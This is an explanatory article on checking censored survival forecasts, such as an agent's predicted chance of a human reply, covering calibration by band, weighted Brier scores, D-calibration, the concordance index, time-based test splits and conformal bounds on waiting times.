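Suppose an agent forecasts a 70% chance of a reply within 30 minutes. If a reply arrives at minute 12, the outcome is "yes", and if none arrives by minute 30, it is "no". If the agent stops waiting at minute 10, the outcome is unknown because nobody observed the remaining 20 minutes. Counting such requests as "no" would make good forecasts look too high, while leaving them out would make good forecasts look too low.

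Even a known outcome is weak evidence of whether a single forecast was good, because if 70% forecasts are accurate, three in ten of those requests will still go unanswered. The agent has to check forecasts in groups, using what it can learn from each request that timed out.

### Calibration and ranking

A forecast is calibrated if its stated chances match how often people reply, so that they answer about 70% of the requests given a 70% chance. It ranks well if requests with higher chances get replies sooner, which a model can do without being calibrated, and vice versa.

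Suppose the true chance of a reply within 30 minutes is 60% for Ana, 40% for Ben and 20% for Carla, and a model predicts 95%, 85% and 75%. The model ranks them correctly, so it is useful for choosing whom to ask. But an agent that waits only when the predicted chance is at least 70% would wait for all three, when it should wait for none. If each person gets the same number of requests, a model that predicts 40% for everyone is calibrated overall but doesn't help the agent choose between them.

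Da Silva and Alvares (2026), in *The C-index illusion*, found a milder case in a published model of hard-drive failure. The model ranked drives almost perfectly, scoring 0.96 out of 1. On average, it gave drives a 12.4% chance of failing within three years, but 14.6% failed. They checked the forecasts on the same drives they had used to fit the model, so the error on new drives could be larger.

### A Kaplan–Meier curve for each band of forecasts

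The most direct check of calibration is to group requests with similar forecasts, calculate a Kaplan–Meier curve for each group, and compare the group's average forecast with 1 − S(30), the estimated share of requests answered within 30 minutes. In this invented test, the agent gave half of the requests in each group a 10-minute timeout and the other half a 30-minute one.

| | Forecasts near 70% | Forecasts near 30% |
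|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Replies within 10 minutes | 40 | 10 |
| Timeouts at 10 minutes | 30 | 45 |
| Replies from 10 to 30 minutes | 15 | 5 |
| Share answered, timeouts counted as "no" | 55% | 15% |
| Share answered, early timeouts dropped | 79% | 27% |
| Kaplan–Meier estimate | 70% | 20% |

In the lower band, 90% of requests were unanswered after 10 minutes. Of the 45 still open at that point, 40 stayed unanswered to minute 30. The estimated chance of an answer within 30 minutes is therefore 1 − 0.90 × 40/45, or 20%, so the 30% forecasts look too high. Dropping the timeouts would have hidden this problem. But the log-log interval for the 20% estimate runs from 12% to 32%, so even 100 requests in a band are too few to rule out 30%.

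*Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) also describes a coarser check, which compares the average predicted curve with a single Kaplan–Meier curve for everybody. Here the average forecast is 50% and the overall estimate is 45%, so the check would show a gap of 5 percentage points, half the error in the lower band.

If some requests became moot before they were answered, the check should compare forecasts with the cumulative incidence of replies. Treating moot requests as censored would overstate the share answered and make correct forecasts look too low. In data on personal loans, da Silva and Alvares found that treating early repayment as censoring raised the estimated share of loans that defaulted within a year from 20.0% to 22.2%.

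### The Brier score with censoring weights

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better. It is a proper score, which means that the true chance gets the best score on average. To allow for timeouts, the analyst uses the same kind of censoring weights as for an estimate of the reply rate:

BS(t) = (1/n) × Σ w × (y − p)².

Here p is the forecast chance of a reply by time t, and y is 1 if a reply came by then and 0 if the request was still unanswered. Let K(x) be the chance that the agent would keep a request open for at least x minutes. The weight w is 1/K(x) for a reply at time x, 1/K(t) for a request still unanswered at t, and zero for a request that timed out before t.

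For the 100 requests with a 70% forecast, K is 1 up to minute 10 and ½ after that.

| Outcome | Requests | Weight | Squared error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply within 10 minutes | 40 | 1 | 0.09 | 3.6 |
| Reply from 10 to 30 minutes | 15 | 2 | 0.09 | 2.7 |
| Unanswered at 30 minutes | 15 | 2 | 0.49 | 14.7 |
| Timeout at 10 minutes | 30 | 0 | Unknown | 0 |

The correct forecast of 70% scores 21.0/100, or 0.21. A forecast of 55% would score 0.23, which is worse. If the analyst counted timeouts as "no", the 70% forecast would score 0.27 and the 55% forecast would score 0.25, so the wrong forecast would score better.

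A Brier score means little without a baseline. A constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and a stricter baseline is the Kaplan–Meier curve from the training data. Da Silva and Alvares scored a model of when users stop taking part in an online forum. Its Brier score worsened from 0.163 at 12 months to 0.194 at 36 months, but the baseline's score also worsened, from 0.189 to 0.226, and the model beat it by about 14% at both times.

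The integrated Brier score averages the Brier score over a range of waiting times, and it can disagree with ranking scores. In the loan data, an ordinary Cox model ranked slightly better than one with boosted trees (0.656 against 0.650) but had a worse integrated Brier score (0.547 against 0.481). With only two models, da Silva and Alvares could not show that the reversal was more than chance. Both integrated Brier scores are far worse than 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%, so either the forecasts or the weights had a serious problem that did not show up in the ranking scores.

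### D-calibration

*Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions* (2018) introduced D-calibration, which checks the whole predicted curve. For each answered request, the analyst finds the predicted S at the time of the reply. If the curves are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a tenth in each tenth of the range.

The final value of S is unknown for a request that timed out, so the analyst spreads the request evenly over the values still possible. If a request timed out when its predicted S was 0.55, its final value must lie between 0 and 0.55. Each of the five lowest tenths therefore gets 0.10/0.55, or 18% of the request, and the tenth from 0.5 to 0.6 gets the remaining 9%.

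The analyst then compares the count nₖ in each tenth with the expected n/10:

χ² = Σ (nₖ − n/10)² / (n/10).

If the curves are right, χ² has less than a 5% chance of exceeding 16.9, and *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) describes 5% as the usual threshold. Suppose there are 100 answered requests, with 14 in each of the five upper tenths and 6 in each of the five lower tenths. Then χ² is 16 and the model passes, although 70% of the replies came before its predicted median. With 1,000 answered requests in the same proportions, χ² is 160 and the model fails badly.

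The result therefore depends on the size of the log as well as the size of the error. For the hard-drive model, with about 17,900 drives, no tenth was off by more than 2.8 percentage points, but the p-value was about 10⁻¹³⁶. But a request that times out almost at once adds a tenth of a request to every count, so a poor model can pass the test when the log is full of such requests.

### The concordance index

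The concordance index, or C-index, measures ranking only. It is the share of comparable pairs in which the request answered sooner had the higher forecast. A pair is comparable if the shorter of its two waits ended in a reply. The example has four requests:

| Request | Wait (minutes) | Ending | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Reply | 80% |
| B | 10 | Timeout | 60% |
| C | 20 | Reply | 50% |
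| D | 30 | Timeout | 55% |

A was answered before any of the others could have been, so it forms three comparable pairs, all in the right order. C and D form a fourth, which is in the wrong order because C was answered first but D had the higher forecast. B can't be compared with C or D because its reply might have come at minute 11 or never. Three of the four comparable pairs are in the right order, so the index is 0.75. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

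Halving every forecast would leave the index at 0.75. The index is not a proper score even for one forecast, such as the chance of a reply within 30 minutes, as *The C-index Multiverse* (2025) notes. It can also be high for trivial reasons. The hard-drive data combined failed drives of every age with healthy drives more than seven years old, which made age a strong clue. Removing the measures of age and use cut the index from 0.96 to 0.87. A model of help requests based only on the fact that people sleep at night could rank requests well across a whole day but be no use at 10:00. An analyst can check for this by comparing only requests sent at similar hours.

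Many researchers still rely on it. In the review by Lillelund and colleagues, about 72% of papers used measures that did not fully fit their aims or their assumptions about censoring.

### What the checks assume about timeouts

All four checks need some form of independent censoring.

| Check | What it measures | Assumption about timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan–Meier by band | Calibration at one waiting time | Independent within each band |
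| Weighted Brier score | Calibration and ranking together | Independent given the facts used in the weights |
| D-calibration | Calibration of the whole curve | Independent given the facts used in the model |
| Concordance index | Ranking | Biased by timeouts unless weighted, then as for the Brier score |

Lillelund and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption fails, using simulated data with known event times. As the link between event times and censoring grew stronger, a Cox model's true integrated Brier score worsened from 0.090 to 0.245. The usual estimates of that score became less accurate, and some could even improve as the true score worsened.

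A random sample of requests left open for the full 30 minutes avoids the problem. The agent knows every outcome in the sample at minute 30, so it can use the ordinary share answered and an unweighted Brier score. Without such a sample, it can still calculate limits on the true share answered without making any assumptions about the hidden outcomes. In the band with 70% forecasts, that share could be from 55% to 85%.

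### Testing on later requests

The requests used to test the model must be separate from those used to fit it, and they should come later. Suppose people answer 80% of requests within an hour from January to June and 40% from July to December. If the analyst splits the year's log at random, both parts have a reply rate of about 60%, and a forecast of 60% appears calibrated. If the analyst instead fits the model to the first nine months, the forecast is 67%, far above the 40% reply rate in the last three months.

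A random split also leaks information between requests sent close together. If Ana was in a two-hour meeting, some of the requests she missed go into the training set and others into the test set. A flexible model can learn from the training requests that few replies came that afternoon, which improves its score on the test requests. In real use, the agent has no replies from the afternoon it is forecasting.

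The training data must include only what was known on the cut-off date. A request sent on 30 September and answered on 2 October was still open when the training period ended, so the analyst should record it as censored on the cut-off date. Repeating the test with several cut-off dates shows whether the result depends on one unusual month.

### Building complaints in New York

*How long until building complaints are dispositioned?*, a tutorial for the tidymodels R packages, is a public example of the whole procedure. It uses 4,234 complaints to New York City's Department of Buildings, which resemble help requests because someone files them and waits. The outcome is the number of days until the department resolves a complaint, and the tutorial treats complaints that are still active as censored. About 10% of complaints were still open after 100 days.

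The tutorial fits models on about 60% of the complaints, compares them on 847 others and keeps the last 847 for a final test. It scores the forecasts every 30 days up to day 300. A complaint that had been open for 76 days when the record ended shows how the weights work.

| Day | Forecast chance of still being open | Weight | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 55.4% | 1.04 | 0.21 |
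| 60 | 36.0% | 1.19 | 0.49 |
| 90 | 24.5% | None | Not scored |

The complaint was open on days 30 and 60, so the errors for those days are 1 − 0.554 and 1 − 0.360 before squaring and weighting. By day 90 its status was unknown.

| Model | Integrated Brier score |
|---|---|
| Weibull, a simple formula for the curve | 0.0512 |
| Cox model with a penalty on large effects | 0.0499 |
| Survival forest | 0.0468 |
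| The same forest on the final test set | 0.0431 |

The forest's score changed by 0.0037 between two random sets of complaints, nearly as much as its lead of 0.0044 over the simplest model. The lead may still be real, since the models were tested on the same 847 complaints, but the tutorial gives no margin of error for it. It also gives no Kaplan–Meier baseline to compare the scores with, and low scores are easy to get late in the range, when nearly every complaint has closed. The first model's Brier scores were worst at 30 and 60 days, probably because outcomes are least certain then, although it was especially good at separating open from closed complaints at those times.

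The split was random, so the test does not show how well the forest would perform on next year's complaints. The forest also used the year of filing as an input, and it would have no training data for a new year. An agent's designer could copy the rest of the procedure but split by date.

### Do complex models beat the Cox model?

In *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data*, the largest neutral comparison, Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024) tested 19 models on 34 public datasets, each with at least 100 observed events and fewer variables than cases. They tuned the models once for concordance and once for the integrated Brier score. A few forests and boosted models ranked better on average than the simpler Cox model, but none was significantly better on either measure.

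A test on 34 datasets can miss small differences, so this result does not prove that the models are equal. Burk and colleagues left out neural networks because they lacked stable software for them, and they split the data at random. Their calibration results are less clear, because they list the Cox model as poorly calibrated in one place and reasonably calibrated in another. The Nelson–Aalen estimate, which gives every case the same curve, was among the best on D-calibration, so passing that test does not show that a model can tell requests apart.

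Newer results favour complex models, but the studies are less neutral. *Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation* (2026) adapted TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on many artificial tables, and compared it with other models on nine medical datasets. Its best version had an average rank of 6.1 on concordance, against 7.0 for the neural network DeepSurv and 12.8 for the Cox model. On one set of intensive-care records, the adapted network scored 0.841 and the Cox model 0.795. The paper was testing its own method, and these scores measure only how well a model ranks cases. *SurvICL* (2026) lists four more pretrained survival models from 2026, none of which was in Burk's comparison.

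The Cox model or the discrete-time model is a sensible start for an agent's log. A more complex model should replace it only if it gets better Brier scores on later requests from the same log.

### Guaranteed bounds on the wait

Conformal prediction uses a separate set of cases, the calibration set, to adjust any model's predictions until they cover a chosen share of outcomes. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) extends it to censored data. The method gives a lower bound on the wait, such as "at least 3 minutes", that holds for at least 90% of new cases. An agent could use the bound to choose a side task it will probably finish before the reply comes.

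The simplest version uses no model. It starts with 19 past requests that the agent had planned to leave open for at least 30 minutes, sorted from shortest wait to longest. If a new request is like the old ones, its wait is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 places in the order. The chance that it is shorter than the second-shortest past wait is 2/20, so that past wait is a 90% lower bound on the new one. The bound would be the same even if all the longer waits had ended in timeouts.

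To promise a reply by 11:00, an agent needs the matching upper bound, which is harder to get. This bound is the 18th-shortest wait. If just two of the 19 requests timed out at 30 minutes, the 18th wait is one of them, so its length is unknown. Holmes and Marandon (2024) note in *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis* that if observation always stops at the same time, the only upper bound sure to be valid is infinity. And if more than 10% of requests never get an answer, no finite 90% upper bound exists, however long the agent listens.

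For their guarantee on the lower bound, Candès and colleagues assume that the log contains the planned timeout of every request, including answered ones. If the timeouts are unrelated to the reply times and to the recorded facts, the guarantee holds for any sample size and any model. If the timeouts depend on recorded facts such as urgency, the method uses weights and the guarantee becomes approximate. The analyst then needs a good model of either the timeouts or the reply times, but doesn't need both.

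An analyst who ignores the timeouts and treats every recorded wait as complete also gets a valid lower bound, because the true wait is never shorter than the recorded one. But this bound may be too low to be useful. Suppose replies take 20 minutes on average and timeouts take 5, and both occur at constant rates. Then 90% of true waits are longer than 2.1 minutes, but the analyst's bound is only 25 seconds. Gui, Hore and colleagues (2022) developed less cautious bounds in *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* and applied them to how long people stay active on a mobile app.

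The 90% is an average over all requests, so the bound could fail more often for Ana and less often for Ben. Candès and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions, no useful bound can guarantee 90% for every combination of facts measured on a continuous scale. Their method can guarantee 90% within a few chosen groups, which would suit an agent with enough requests per responder. All of these guarantees assume that new requests resemble old ones. *Weighted Conformal Prediction for Survival Analysis under Covariate Shift* (Shin, Lee and Kang, 2025) allows for a change in the mix of requests, but not for people who change how fast they answer the same kind of request.

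Two methods from 2026 add upper bounds and updates during the wait. *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Wang, Levis and colleagues, 2026) uses what has happened since the start to give intervals for cases still waiting at a chosen time. On two medical datasets, these intervals were up to 60% shorter than ones based only on facts known at the start. *Dynamic prediction intervals for survival times* (Carvisiglia, Ranciati and Signorelli, 2026) addresses the same task, but its guarantee holds only in the limit as the sample grows. The first method requires every event time to have some chance of being observed, and an agent that never waits beyond 30 minutes breaks this condition.

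Mao (2026), in *Conformal prediction for censored life history data*, limits the forecast to a fixed period. For help requests with a 60-minute limit, the agent would predict the time to a reply or 60 minutes, whichever is shorter. An upper bound of 60 minutes would then mean only that the reply may not come within the hour. The agent must still leave some requests of every kind open for the full hour.

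Mao's method also uses some timed-out requests that other methods discard. Suppose the predicted interval is 5 to 60 minutes. Once a request has gone unanswered for 5 minutes, its capped wait is certain to fall inside the interval, so a timeout at minute 10 counts as a success for the forecast. If the interval is 5 to 30 minutes, the same timeout doesn't show whether the capped wait falls inside it.

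### What a log of 50, 500 or 5,000 requests can support

The table shows the approximate margin of error, in percentage points, for the chance of a reply within 20 minutes. These margins apply if the larger logs have the same pattern of replies and timeouts as the ten-request log, and the analyst keeps the latest fifth of each log for testing.

| Requests in the log | One curve from the whole log | Overall check on the latest fifth | Check in each of five bands |
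|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±17 | ±37 | Too few |
| 500 | ±5 | ±12 | ±26 |
| 5,000 | ±2 | ±4 | ±8 |

With 50 requests, the agent can use a single Kaplan–Meier curve with its confidence interval, and partial pooling for individual responders. A test on ten held-out requests would reveal only large errors. A 90% conformal lower bound is possible because it needs only nine suitable requests, but a 99% bound needs 99.

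With 500 requests, about half of them answered, the log has more events than the minimum in Burk's comparison. That is enough to fit a Cox or discrete-time model with a few predictors, such as working hours, urgency and the most frequent responders. The latest 100 requests are enough to detect forecasts that are about 12 points too high or too low overall, but not to identify which band of forecasts is wrong. Passing a D-calibration test on those 100 requests would be only weak evidence that the forecasts are well calibrated.

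With 5,000 requests, the analyst can check separate bands, compare a forest with a Cox model and estimate effects for individual hours. But an agent that sends ten requests a day needs 500 days to collect them, and people's habits may have changed by then. The agent may have only a few hundred recent requests for testing today's forecasts.
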